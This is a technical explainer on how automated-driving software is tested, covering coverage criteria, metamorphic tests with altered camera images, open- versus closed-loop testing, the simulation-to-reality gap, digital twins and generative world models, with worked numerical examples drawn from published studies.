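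More fundamentally, Sifakis complains that nobody has a *coverage criterion* for automated driving, a rule for deciding when tests have covered all possible dangerous situations. Engineers have such criteria for conventional software and can check, for example, that the tests have executed every instruction. Without one for driving, he argues, there is no scientific basis for claiming that a robotaxi is safe. Sifakis has a stake in the industry, having advised the robotaxi company Caocao since June 2026, but he made the technical argument in detail with Li and colleagues the year before.

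Part of that argument is that a car following random routes may drive a very long way without meeting a roundabout, because CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two. The more original part is that coverage saves work only if the car's behaviour in one test predicts its behaviour in similar tests, and Li and colleagues found that for most autopilots it does not.

In one test, CARLA's own autopilot approached a junction at 5 m/s while another car was 27.6 metres away. It accelerated and crossed safely. Partway through, it was doing 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and the cars collided. All eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and seven were when braking. The restart itself may cause part of the inconsistency, if it erased a plan the software had been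 following. Even so, the first test did not show that the autopilot could cross safely when started from a point partway through.

A tester can estimate the failure rate without testing every possible scenario. Suppose the tester draws three million scenarios at random from the operational distribution and the simulated car fails in none of them. The tester can then be 95% confident that the failure rate in the simulation is below one in a million, by the same rule as for failure-free miles. This holds however many scenarios exist and however erratically the car behaves from one to the next, because random sampling does not assume that the result of one test predicts the result of another.

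Nor would complete coverage be enough. Zhao and colleagues point out that it shows which parts of the domain the tests have reached, but not how often the car will fail there. Suppose a tester divides the domain into 10,000 cells and runs one test in each. A car that fails once in every 100,000 scenarios, in every cell, would have a 90% chance of passing them all. To estimate the residual risk, the assessor needs the failure rate θᵢ within each kind of scenario and its share of real driving, Opᵢ:

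θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

Ten billion simulated miles without a death would limit the death rate to 0.03 per 100 million miles, about a thirty-sixth of Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark, if the miles were a random sample of real driving, all used the same software, and the simulator made no relevant errors. Sifakis is therefore wrong that such a total could prove nothing without a coverage criterion. His objection does hold when a company publishes only the total, because outsiders cannot tell whether the miles were a random sample or how many software versions they include.

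Coverage also matters for sampling, because a tester cannot draw a situation that the traffic model does not contain. For example, a model built only from Waymo's driving on city streets would have had no freeway construction zones. A list of road types, weather conditions and temporary changes can help testers notice such a gap before they calculate a rate. They would then have to observe real traffic to find out how often the missing situation occurs.

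## Testing with altered recordings of real driving

Testers alter real recordings partly for the realistic background and partly to save money, since the original labels often remain correct. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) cites an average price of $0.86 for labelling one segment of an image. An image often has 15 to 30 segments, so labelling it costs roughly $13 to $26. A tester who has paid for labels on a recording of a sunny afternoon can darken it to dusk and reuse them, because the objects in it are still in the same places.

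### Rules that stand in for a right answer

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how a program's output may change when its input changes in a specified way. *Metamorphic testing* checks whether the program follows the rule. For example, an engineer can test software that calculates sines without knowing the sine of 0.3, because the results for 0.3 and −0.3 must be equal in size and opposite in sign. If they are not, the software has a fault.

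The same idea works for steering. Let f(x) be the steering angle that a neural network computes from image x, and let τ(x) be the same image with rain added. Rain does not bend the road, so the two angles should be nearly equal:

|f(τ(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the tolerance. If it is 2 degrees, a network that steers 5 degrees left on the dry image passes if it steers 6 degrees left on the rainy one and fails if it steers 1 degree right. Several slightly different angles may all be safe, so a tight tolerance causes false alarms, but a loose one misses real faults. The rule compares the network only with itself, so a network that steers off the road at the same angle on both images passes.

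*DeepTest* (2017), an early testing tool for steering networks, instead compares the output with h, the angle that a human driver chose when the recording was made:

(f(τ(x)) − h)² ≤ λ · MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and the tester chooses λ. If the network's typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.5 degrees and λ is 4, the tolerance is 3 degrees. This rule can catch the network that steers toward the ditch both times, but it also flags errors the alteration didn't cause. If the errors are normally distributed, about 5% of the unaltered images break the rule when λ is 4.

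### From blur to snow

DeepTest evaluated three networks that had come second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online education company. It altered images in nine ways: it brightened them by adding a constant to every pixel value, changed their contrast, blurred, rotated, shifted, enlarged and slanted them, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters.

They chose combinations of alterations using *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that respond above a set threshold to at least one test image. Their search favoured combinations that activated new neurons, because they assumed that images activating similar neurons lead to similar behaviour. Measuring coverage requires access to the network's internals, so this is not black-box testing, although the steering rule needs only the network's outputs.

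The tests revealed thousands of errors, and the researchers wrote that many could lead to fatal collisions. However, some of the alterations probably changed the correct steering. Shifting the picture sideways makes the car appear to be in a different part of the lane, which may call for a steering correction. The researchers meant their rule to apply only to small geometric changes, but their settings included rotations of up to 30 degrees and sixfold enlargement.

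*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argued that DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic. The fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and the rain was a set of lines drawn over the picture. When a network failed on such an image, testers could not tell whether the network or the testing tool was at fault.

Their alternative was *image translation*, in which a neural network learns to convert pictures from one style to another. It needs a collection of pictures in each style, but they don't have to show the same places. For snow, it works as follows:

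1. An encoder compresses a dry-weather frame into a code that should describe the content of the scene, such as the course of the road.
2. A generator trained on snowy pictures turns the code into an image of the same scene in snow.
3. During training, another network tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder.

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos. They removed rainy frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen, so their artificial rain scenes lacked wipers, which can block a real camera's view. They then altered real Udacity recordings to show snow or rain and compared each network's steering on the original and altered frames.

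They too reported thousands of inconsistencies across three networks. The two recordings they used contain 20,826 frames, so testing every frame in two kinds of weather on three networks gives about 125,000 comparisons. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so at 20 frames per second, one difficult bend lasting five seconds could produce 100 failures in a single network. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many separate faults the networks had.

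Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their images by comparing them by eye with frames from YouTube. Their images look better than DeepTest's, but this comparison cannot rule out that the networks were reacting to traces left by the image translation.

### Inserting a child

Adding a pedestrian to a recording requires a different rule, because the output is now supposed to change. If D(x) is the list of objects that a detector finds in the original data, the new list should be

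D(τ(x)) = D(x) + the inserted child

apart from any object that the child now hides. A detector that leaves out the child has failed, and so has one that finds the child but loses the van next to them.

A child added to a recording has to fit the geometry of the scene. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 metres tall and 12 metres away should be 1,000 × 1.2 / 12 = 100 pixels high. If a parked car stands between the camera and the child's legs, the tester has to cover the legs. In lidar data, the tester adds laser reflections from the child's body and deletes the reflections from the wall behind that the child would have blocked. If the recording includes both camera and lidar data, the child must be in the same place in both.

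If a child inserted into a recording has no shadow, the test result may depend more on the editing than on the detector. Real children cast shadows in sunlight, so a detector that partly relies on shadows might work well on the road and fail this test. A hard edge left by the editing may have the opposite effect and make the child easier to find. Song and colleagues list low fidelity as a weakness of early datasets that combined images with 3D models.

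A useful control is to replace a real pedestrian whom the detector has found with an inserted one of the same size, in the same place and posture. If the detector misses the inserted pedestrian, the editing is the likely cause.

### Restyling the whole scene

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that creates a picture by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a written description. It can turn a picture of a summer road into an autumn one, so the tester doesn't have to collect autumn driving videos. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of doing this. The study altered simulator images instead of road recordings, so it tests the alteration methods, but its images lack the real backgrounds found in recordings.

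Researchers tested four lane-keeping networks in nine conditions, including autumn, desert, night and a dust storm. The tests were closed-loop, with software restyling each simulator image before the network received it. Diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds to restyle an image, so the researchers trained a smaller network for each condition and method to imitate the diffusion model's output in about 12 milliseconds.

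A test counted as a failure if the car collided with something or left its lane. An automatic check compared the shape of the road before and after each alteration and rejected images in which the shape had changed too much.

| Method | What the diffusion model can change | Images rejected by the check | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing ("change season to autumn") | The whole image | About 48% | 411 |
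| Inpainting | Everything except the road | Under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | Everything, guided by the outlines in the original image | 12% | 92 |

The three methods produced 600 failures in total, compared with 31 in the simulator's own weather and lighting. Each network had 27 restyled runs, probably more runs than it had in the simulator's own conditions, which would explain part of the difference.

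More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing, the method whose images people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the networks. These images were also the least like the training data, so the networks may have failed because the conditions were unfamiliar, which is the kind of failure the test was meant to find. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. A developer who ranked the methods by number of failures would choose instruction-editing, even though its failures are the hardest to interpret.

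After further training on a mixture of original images and some of the altered, restyled ones, the networks had 35% fewer failures on average in the simulator's own conditions. The extra training itself may account for part of this improvement, but the result suggests that altered images can help developers even when assessors cannot use them to estimate a failure rate.

The researchers also tried restyling on InterFuser, a more capable system that uses three cameras and lidar, in ten city scenarios in CARLA. It ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in the restyled scenes, and did neither in the original ones. However, the restyled tests covered several conditions and the originals only one, so InterFuser had more opportunities to fail. Restyling changed only the camera images, not the lidar data. That is reasonable for a change of scenery, but in real fog or a dust storm the lidar data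 would probably get worse too, so those tests may have been too easy.

### When the right answer changes

An altered image is a valid test only if the tester still knows the right answer. Fog shows how this can go wrong. According to Koschmieder's law, a standard model of visibility in fog, the contrast of an object at distance d falls to a fraction

e^(−kd)

of its value in clear air, where k depends on the density of the fog. By convention, visibility ends where 5% of the contrast remains, which makes k about 3 divided by the visibility distance. If visibility is 50 metres, a child 12 metres away keeps 49% of the original contrast, one 40 metres away keeps 9%, and one 60 metres away keeps less than 3%.

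A detector should still find the nearest child. The farthest child may have disappeared from the image, although the label from the clear recording still marks one there. If the tester reuses that label, the detector fails the test for missing a child who isn't visible. The right driving decision also changes, because the car should slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see.

To apply the law, the tester needs to know how far away everything in the image is. A filter that adds the same haze everywhere gives nearby objects too much fog or distant ones too little. The 18 street scenes in FRIDA, a 2010 dataset that Song and colleagues describe, are computer-generated, so each comes with a depth map. Each also has four foggy versions. An ordinary camera recording has no depth map, so the tester must estimate one or take distances from lidar.

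Zhang and colleagues expected a network to steer in roughly the same way on a snowy road as on a dry one, but Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain because a slippery surface may require different steering even if the road has the same shape. Excluding them is safer for a test of driving, since a car that takes a bend in snow at its dry-road speed may slide off even with the original steering angle. For a test of only whether the network can still detect the bend, Zhang and colleagues' simpler rule may be good enough.

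#### Checks by people and software

Baresi and colleagues asked people to compare 108 pairs of original and altered images and decide whether the road had the same shape and direction. They deliberately chose half of the pairs from images that their automatic check had rejected. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People judged the road unchanged | People judged the road changed |
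|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports that the check wrongly accepted 3% of the images, or 3 of all 87. But a tester uses only the 51 accepted images, and 3 of those, or 6%, were invalid. With so few images, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. The check also rejected a quarter of the images that people considered valid. This is less serious because the tester can generate more, but the test could become easier if the rejected images tend to be the difficult ones.

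When a network rarely fails on valid images, even a few invalid ones can cause most of the failures. Suppose it fails on one in 1,000 valid images but on half of the invalid ones. If 6% of the test images are invalid, they cause about 97% of the failures. Someone then has to inspect each failure before counting it.

The check also covers only the objects it is set up to compare. It uses a neural network to mark the road in both images and measures how well the two areas match. This version could have accepted an image in which the diffusion model had painted over a child at the roadside. For the city tests in CARLA, the researchers therefore added pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights to the comparison.

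### What a fixed recording cannot show

A test with altered images is still open-loop. If the car slows down for the added fog, the recording continues at its original speed.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured how many failures open-loop tests miss. The researchers tested three steering networks from the Udacity competition in 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather. In open loop, they gave each network a fixed sequence of images and compared its steering with angles that the simulator had calculated from the road. A network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In closed loop, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

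| Network | Failed in closed loop | Of these, passed in open loop | Failed only in open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

Open-loop testing missed 150 of the 224 failures, about two-thirds. Only two scenarios failed in open loop alone. Both were borderline, and the car would have drifted too far on a longer road.

Passing a scenario in open loop gave almost no evidence of safety. In closed loop, the networks failed 83% of all scenarios and 77% of the scenarios they had passed in open loop. Failing in open loop was more informative, since 74 of 76 such cases also failed in closed loop, but about 63 would be expected to fail at the overall rate.

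In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, but in closed loop the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating. At 30 km/h, a car heading 1 degree off course drifts a metre sideways in about seven seconds without correction. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) argues that nobody can work out in advance which small prediction errors will lead to a failure.

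The researchers then looked for conditions in which the less demanding open-loop test would be enough, such as straight roads or particular weather. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, none of the rules they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed from one network to another.

#### A replication with a small physical car

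*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated the comparison and found much closer agreement. It replicated an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), but its two main criticisms also apply to the 2021 version.

Averaging over a whole drive can hide a large error at the end. If a network is wrong by half a degree for 57 seconds and then by 10 degrees for three seconds, its average error is about 1 degree, and it passes. Also, the reference steering angles came from the simulator's own autopilot, which stayed in its lane. Once the network had drifted, its view of the road was from positions the autopilot had never been in.

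Stocco and colleagues trained versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for a simulator and for a small radio-controlled car. As the car drove, they corrupted its camera images with 18 effects, including noise, blur and fog, until it left the road. They examined only the last three seconds before each failure. For each image from those seconds, they found the most similar training image and treated the human driver's steering angle for it as correct.

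With this method, the steering error exceeded 2.5 degrees before 34 of 36 failures in the simulator and 32 of 36 with the physical car. Averaging the error over the whole drive in the simulator, as the original study had done, missed 20 of the 36 failures. Averaging therefore seems to explain much of the original disagreement.

However, a tester can select the last three seconds before a failure only after the car has failed in closed loop. The images also came from the network's own drive, including the moments when the car was leaving the road. The replication shows that large steering errors usually precede a failure, but not that a tester could predict a failure from a recording of someone else's drive. The two studies are compatible if small errors take the car to unfamiliar positions, where its errors become large. A recording of a careful human driver contains few images from such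 positions, no matter how a tester alters it.

The physical car also produced false alarms. In 9 of 36 cases without a failure, its steering differed from the human driver's by more than 2.5 degrees on average. The researchers examined Autumn's false alarms and found that the network had a different driving style from the human's. On one bend, it steered fully to the right where the human had steered moderately, but still stayed on the road. Any rule that treats a recorded human steering angle as the right answer, including DeepTest's, can therefore count safe driving as an error.

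Corrupting the images while the car is driving avoids the limits of a fixed recording, but doing this to a full-sized car in traffic would deliberately impair its vision near other people. Stocco and colleagues did it with a toy-sized car on an 11-metre track printed on a mat.

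## Why simulated and real results differ

Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term "reality gap" for differences between simulation and reality in what the sensors receive, in how the car behaves and in properties such as timing. These differences matter to a tester when they change the conclusion of the test. A simulated picture of a child at dusk can look artificial and still make a car brake at the right moment. An extra delay of 0.15 seconds before braking is hard to notice in a video, but it can cause a collision in a test the car would otherwise have passed.

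### Problems that resemble a reality gap

*Domain shift* is a difference between two sets of data, usually the data a network was trained on and the data it processes in use. A detector trained in Phoenix and used in a snowy city is subject to domain shift even when no simulation is involved. Domain shift can also make simulated and real results differ, since a network trained only on real photographs may fail in a simulator because rendered images differ from its training data.

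A system lacks *robustness* if small changes in its input disrupt its behaviour. Suppose that, both in simulation and on a track, a car brakes for a child in clear air but not in drizzle. The car has a fault, and the simulation has revealed it correctly.

A *flaky* simulator gives different results when a tester repeats the same test, so a simulated result can differ from a track result even when the car fails equally often in both settings. Suppose a car fails 30% of the repeats of a test in simulation and 30% on the track. A single simulated run and a single track run would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Testers therefore have to repeat the test in both settings and compare the failure rates. Repetition doesn't correct a real gap, such as one caused by a wrong tyre model in the simulator.

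### False confidence and false alarms

If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this *false confidence*. A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that does not happen in reality. The table shows invented results for 1,000 scenarios, each run in both settings:

| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
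|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 49 |
| Passes in simulation | 5 | 931 |

The simulated and real results agree on 94.6% of the scenarios, but a simulator that passed every car in every scenario would agree on 98%. This simulator misses a quarter of the real failures, and about three-quarters of the failures it produces are false. Its overall failure rate is 6.4%, compared with 2% in the real tests, so a simulator can overstate how often a car fails and still miss real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish the full table for paired tests and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark.

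False confidence is usually the more serious error. The five missed failures could injure someone, while the 49 false alarms mostly waste engineering time. Missed failures are also less likely to be discovered, because engineers have a reason to repeat a test on a track after a simulated crash but not after a pass.

False alarms can do harm. If a detector mistakes a rendering fault for a pedestrian, engineers might make it less sensitive and cause it to miss real people. A team that has investigated dozens of false alarms may also start to dismiss real failures. A stricter pass mark, such as requiring the car to stop at least a metre short of a pedestrian, reduces false confidence but produces more false alarms.

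### How errors reach the verdict

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, and an error in any of them can lead to a wrong verdict. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 30 km/h when a child appears 12 metres ahead and stands still. If the car starts braking after 0.7 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops 1.2 metres short of the child. Each row of the table changes one thing in this example.

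| Component | Error in the simulation | Route to the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | Rain appears in the images, but the road keeps its dry grip | Real braking falls to 5 m/s², and the car hits the child at about 10 km/h | False confidence |
| Other road users | The driver behind never reacts | The simulated car is hit from behind when it brakes; a real driver would have slowed down | False alarm |
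| Sensing | Images at dusk contain no camera noise | Real noise hides the child for another 0.25 seconds, and the car hits the child at about 13 km/h | False confidence |
| Localisation | The software receives the car's exact position | The real estimate is a metre off, so the map places the child on the pavement and the car does not brake | False confidence |
| Vehicle motion | The model makes the car too heavy and its braking too weak, at 5 m/s² | The simulated car hits the child, but the real one stops in time | False alarm |
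| Computing hardware | A desktop computer runs the network 0.15 seconds faster than the car's own computer | The real car travels another 1.25 metres before braking and hits the child | False confidence |

A simulation error is more likely to change a test's result when the vehicle only narrowly passes or fails. If the child appeared 20 metres ahead, the errors in grip, camera noise, braking and computing speed would not change the result. A simulator may therefore match real results in hundreds of easy tests but differ from them in most of the difficult ones.

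Errors can also cancel each other out, so a match between simulation and reality at one speed is poor evidence of a match at another. Suppose a simulated car starts braking after 0.5 seconds, while the real car takes 0.7, but decelerates at only 5.2 m/s² instead of 7. At 30 km/h it stops about 1.2 metres short of the child, just like the real car. If an engineer corrects only the brakes, the simulated car stops 2.9 metres short, so fixing one error makes the result less accurate. At 50 km/h the original errors no longer cancel, and the simulated car needs 25.5 metres to stop while the real one needs 23.5.

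Some tests leave out a component. A developer can test planning software by giving it a perfect list of objects, which is a sensible way to find planning faults. However, this doesn't test how the planner would respond if the camera detected a child late or gave the wrong position for the child.

### Tests repeated on physical vehicles

The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the same test both in simulation and physically. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a full-size vehicle. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont's team specified scenarios in simulation, then ran matching ones with the real car, and measured the paths driven and collisions, among other things.

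It is hard to match a simulated test to a real one. If the real car brakes a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, the two cars are in different situations from then on, and later differences can't be used to identify which part of the simulator was wrong. The two tests also need matching clocks, the same starting positions and the same definition of failure.

Using a small car makes it practical to repeat physical failures. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco and colleagues, 2022) compared a small physical car with its *digital twin*, a simulated copy of that particular vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to the physical car.

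*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later study of the same kind of car found no statistically detectable difference between the steering angles of the real car and its simulated twin for three lane-keeping networks. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because comparing distributions ignores when each angle occurred. A car that steers left and then right has the same distribution of angles as one that steers right and then left, but on an S-shaped road one of them would leave its lane. Neither finding establishes that the results would hold for a full-size car, which is heavier and faster and has more complicated sensors.

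### The same test in different simulators

Most companies that test driving software for others do not have a digital twin of the vehicle. Biagiola and colleagues write that a twin can take up to five years to build, and that manufacturers rarely share theirs. Testing companies often use general-purpose simulators instead, so the choice of simulator can affect the test results. Biagiola and colleagues describe how researchers had earlier run many scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and got inconsistent results for both the car's behaviour and its safety violations.

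Biagiola and colleagues used two freely available simulators. BeamNG models a vehicle as a network of masses and springs that can deform, while Udacity's simulator treats it as a rigid body. The researchers made the roads look alike in both, trained three lane-keeping networks, and compared the results with those from the digital twin of a 1:16 scale car.

In an open-loop test of one network, steering errors were smaller in BeamNG than in the twin and larger in Udacity, so testing only in BeamNG would have overestimated the network's performance and testing only in Udacity would have underestimated it. In four of six comparisons, pooling the errors from both simulators gave a distribution closer to the twin's than either simulator gave alone. In the other two, Udacity alone was closer. Pooling probably helped because the simulators erred in opposite directions, and it would not help if both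 underestimated the errors.

The researchers also generated 10,260 roads for closed-loop tests. Single simulators' results had correlations of 0.39 to 0.79 with the twin's, and the pair's had correlations of 0.59 to 0.94, according to slides from a lecture by Stocco (2026) in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*.

The pair counts a failure only when it occurs in both simulators. Biagiola and colleagues chose this rule because track time is limited and they wanted to spend it on failures that were likely to be real. The choice has a cost. Suppose each simulator misses 10% of real failures and produces false alarms in 10% of safe tests, and that their errors are independent:

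| Rule | Real failures missed | False alarms in safe tests |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 10% | 10% |
| Count a failure only if both simulators show it | 19% | 1% |
| Count a failure if either simulator shows it | 1% | 19% |

The rule that saves a developer's track time almost doubles the number of missed failures. An assessor worried about false confidence should prefer the last rule, though it works less well if the simulators share an error, such as a camera model without glare. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with physical tests, and this study used a simulation as its reference.

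In the same study, Biagiola and colleagues trained one version of each network on ordinary simulated images and another on images that a neural network had made to look like photographs. On 25 test roads in the digital twin, the average success rate was 69% for the first version and 95% for the second. The roads and the car were the same, which suggests that the appearance of the images can matter a lot. However, the networks were trained separately, so appearance may not explain the whole difference, and the results do not show which version would drive better on a real track.

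### Synthetic crashes compared with real ones

A simulator can also differ from reality in the mix of situations it produces. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi) compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset generated by a program that searched for dangerous situations for the Apollo driving system on a map of San Francisco. The real ones came from reports companies filed in California up to June 2023, and all happened while the vehicle was driving itself.

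| | Simulated collisions | Real collisions |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49.2% | 5.0% |
| In the dark with street lights | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| Rear-end | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| Sideswipe | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| With a pedestrian | 10.1% | 0.4% |

The search chose the conditions, so the simulated percentages do not forecast real ones. The simulated crashes may still be possible despite the differences, and a developer may want far more tests with pedestrians than real crash reports would provide.

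The simulated rain in DeepScenario may have had little effect on the sensors or tyres. DeepScenario used sunny and rainy weather equally often, and the collisions were split almost evenly between them (533 and 516), so rain seems to have made crashes no more likely. It could also be that the driving system was as good in the rain, or that the search was good enough to find crashes in any weather.

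It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, so the 5% of real crashes that happened in rain seems low, but companies may have tested less in the rain. Song and colleagues could not check this because the real reports do not include how far the cars drove in each kind of weather.

In an interview, DeepScenario's first author confirmed several faults in the simulator. Vehicles could fly into the air after a collision, and the weather changed instantly instead of gradually. The simulator could not produce snow, roadworks or holes in the road. Nine of the 282 real crashes involved an unusual road condition, including two in construction or repair zones.

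The researchers compared individual simulated crashes with real ones and found that many were similar. However, they used only five broad categories: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision, so two rear-end crashes on a dry, sunny day count as identical even if one happened at 10 km/h and the other at 60 km/h.

### What researchers measure and what companies report

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications for research on the gap between simulation and reality and found 235 relevant studies. Of these, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and 76 of those also measured it. The other 56 only measured it. Sensing was the most common subject, and 84 studies dealt with it alone. No study focused mainly on localisation, although seven included it among their targets.

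The mapping also sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Only 34 reported any safety outcome. A study that makes simulated images look more like photographs, for example, may report a better image score without checking whether the car brakes differently or still passes the test.

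Even a study that reports all four kinds of measurement may not connect them. To show that an image error causes a wrong verdict, researchers would have to change the image and nothing else, then follow the effect through detection and braking to the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had done this. Of the 235 studies, 89 had no driving system or component under test because they concerned only the simulator or test equipment.

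The mapping covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018 and leaves out company reports, so manufacturers may have better evidence than appears in the published research. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a limited view of industrial practice, based on interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The practitioners described differences between simulation and reality in sensor behaviour, materials, reflections and physical interactions. They thought a simulator's quality depends on its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing a camera.

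According to one engineer, simulated and real results can differ even if the simulated street is accurate, because the vehicle runs a different version of the neural network from the one tested. Developers usually build a network with software such as PyTorch, then compress and convert it to run on the vehicle's less powerful computer. The converted network may respond more slowly or give different outputs, so companies repeat their simulated tests after the conversion.

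The interviewees knew of no established way to decide when scenarios were realistic enough. The study had nine participants, seven of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can identify problems but not show how common they are.

### Scenes from neural reconstruction and world models

Neural reconstruction reduces the most visible part of the gap because it takes the scene's appearance from real recordings. One popular technique, *3D Gaussian splatting*, represents a street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that the technique still had difficulty with physical materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

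The reconstructed scene is most trustworthy near the path of the car that recorded it, but dangerous mistakes often take a car off that path. If the recording car drove straight past a row of parked vehicles and the system under test moves 1.5 metres to the left, the simulated camera looks into a space between two vehicles that the original camera never saw. A child might be standing there, but the reconstruction has no measurements of that space and has to fill it in. Lambertenghi and colleagues note more generally that matching a recording does not show that a learned simulator is correct once the car leaves the recorded path.

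World models go further and generate what happens next. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Waymo's announcement of a world model that can generate data for several sensors under the tester's control. They suggest four things to check in such a system, which are easy to picture with a child near a parked van:

- **New viewpoints:** the child should have the right size and shape when the car approaches from another angle.
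- **Reactions:** the child and other drivers should respond plausibly when the car brakes or swerves.
- **Consistency over time:** a child who walks behind the van should not vanish or come out as an adult.
- **Agreement between sensors:** the lidar should place the child at the distance shown in the camera image.

A world model can improve on recorded traffic by letting other road users react to the vehicle being tested, but it makes errors harder to trace. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can look up the road's grip or see that roadworks are missing. A world model, which is learned like the driving system it tests, may contain no separate value for grip, so testers have to infer its errors from what it generates.

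Established developers have built their own simulators for years, such as Waymo's Simulation City and Wayve's Infinity Simulator, which Biagiola and colleagues list as digital twins. For outside researchers, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend modular simulators such as AlpaSim, which could help them study how errors spread, even through end-to-end systems. For example, a tester could replace only the camera model and see whether the verdict changes. Any update to a learned simulator may make it more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others, so earlier comparisons with real tests may no longer apply.

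### When the generator and the car learn from the same recordings

A company may train both its driving system and its world model on recordings from its own fleet. This is convenient because the recordings show the streets its cars drive on, as captured by the sensors they use. But if something is missing from the recordings, neither the driving system nor the world model can learn it from them.

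Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 involves a child on a low scooter, and the recordings contain 5,000 encounters. There is a 61% chance that they include no such child. If they include none, neither the driving system nor a generator trained on the same recordings has an example to learn from. Training the generator on 5,000 separate encounters would give a 39% chance that its data included the missing case. Separate data therefore help, but they don't guarantee that the test will include the situation, especially if the fleets that collected the two datasets drive in the same city at the same hours.

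If developers first trained the generator on general video, it may be able to draw something the fleet never encountered, such as a child on a scooter. But general video contains no lidar measurements, so the generator might produce a convincing picture with unrealistic laser reflections.

Training the detector and the generator on the same labels can cause a similar problem. Suppose the people who labelled the recordings often overlooked children mostly hidden by parked cars. The detector may learn to ignore such children. When a tester asks the generator for "a child behind a parked car", it may draw one who is clearly visible, because most of the children with that label were visible. The detector then passes the test, and the tester wrongly concludes that it can find hidden children.

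The recordings also reflect the behaviour of whoever was driving. If careful drivers always slowed down near children, the recordings would contain many children in front of slow cars and hardly any in front of fast ones. A world model could learn from this that a fast car usually means an empty road. If the system under test then failed to slow down, the model might generate a street with no children, so the car's mistake would make the test easier.

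All three problems tend to produce false confidence. A crash in simulation is still worth investigating, because engineers can try to reproduce it on a track. A pass is much weaker evidence, because even a million passes may all depend on the same omission from the generated world. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation data separate from data used to train or calibrate the driving system or the simulator.

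For a stronger check, a company could set aside entire districts and seasons, along with real crashes and near misses recorded by others. It could then reconstruct those events on a track and in the generator, and see whether the car fails in the same ones in both. If the car fails an event only on the track, the generator lacks something that matters, even if its images look realistic.

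## Measuring whether a synthetic data source can be trusted

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses someone in 10 of 100 real street scenes. A tester makes a synthetic twin of each scene, with the same people in the same places, and the detector misses someone in 10 of the twins too. The miss rates are equal, but the misses may or may not fall in the same scenes:

| | Nine misses coincide | One miss coincides |
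|---|---|---|
| Missed in both | 9 | 1 |
| Missed only in the real scene | 1 | 9 |
| Missed only in the twin | 1 | 9 |
| Missed in neither | 89 | 81 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0 |

The formula for two sensor channels, P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p), gives the correlation. With p = 0.1 and nine shared misses, 0.09 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so ρ is 0.89. A single shared miss gives a correlation of zero, because about one miss would coincide by chance. A developer who fixed the causes of all ten synthetic misses would fix nine of the real ones if nine were shared, but only one if one were shared.

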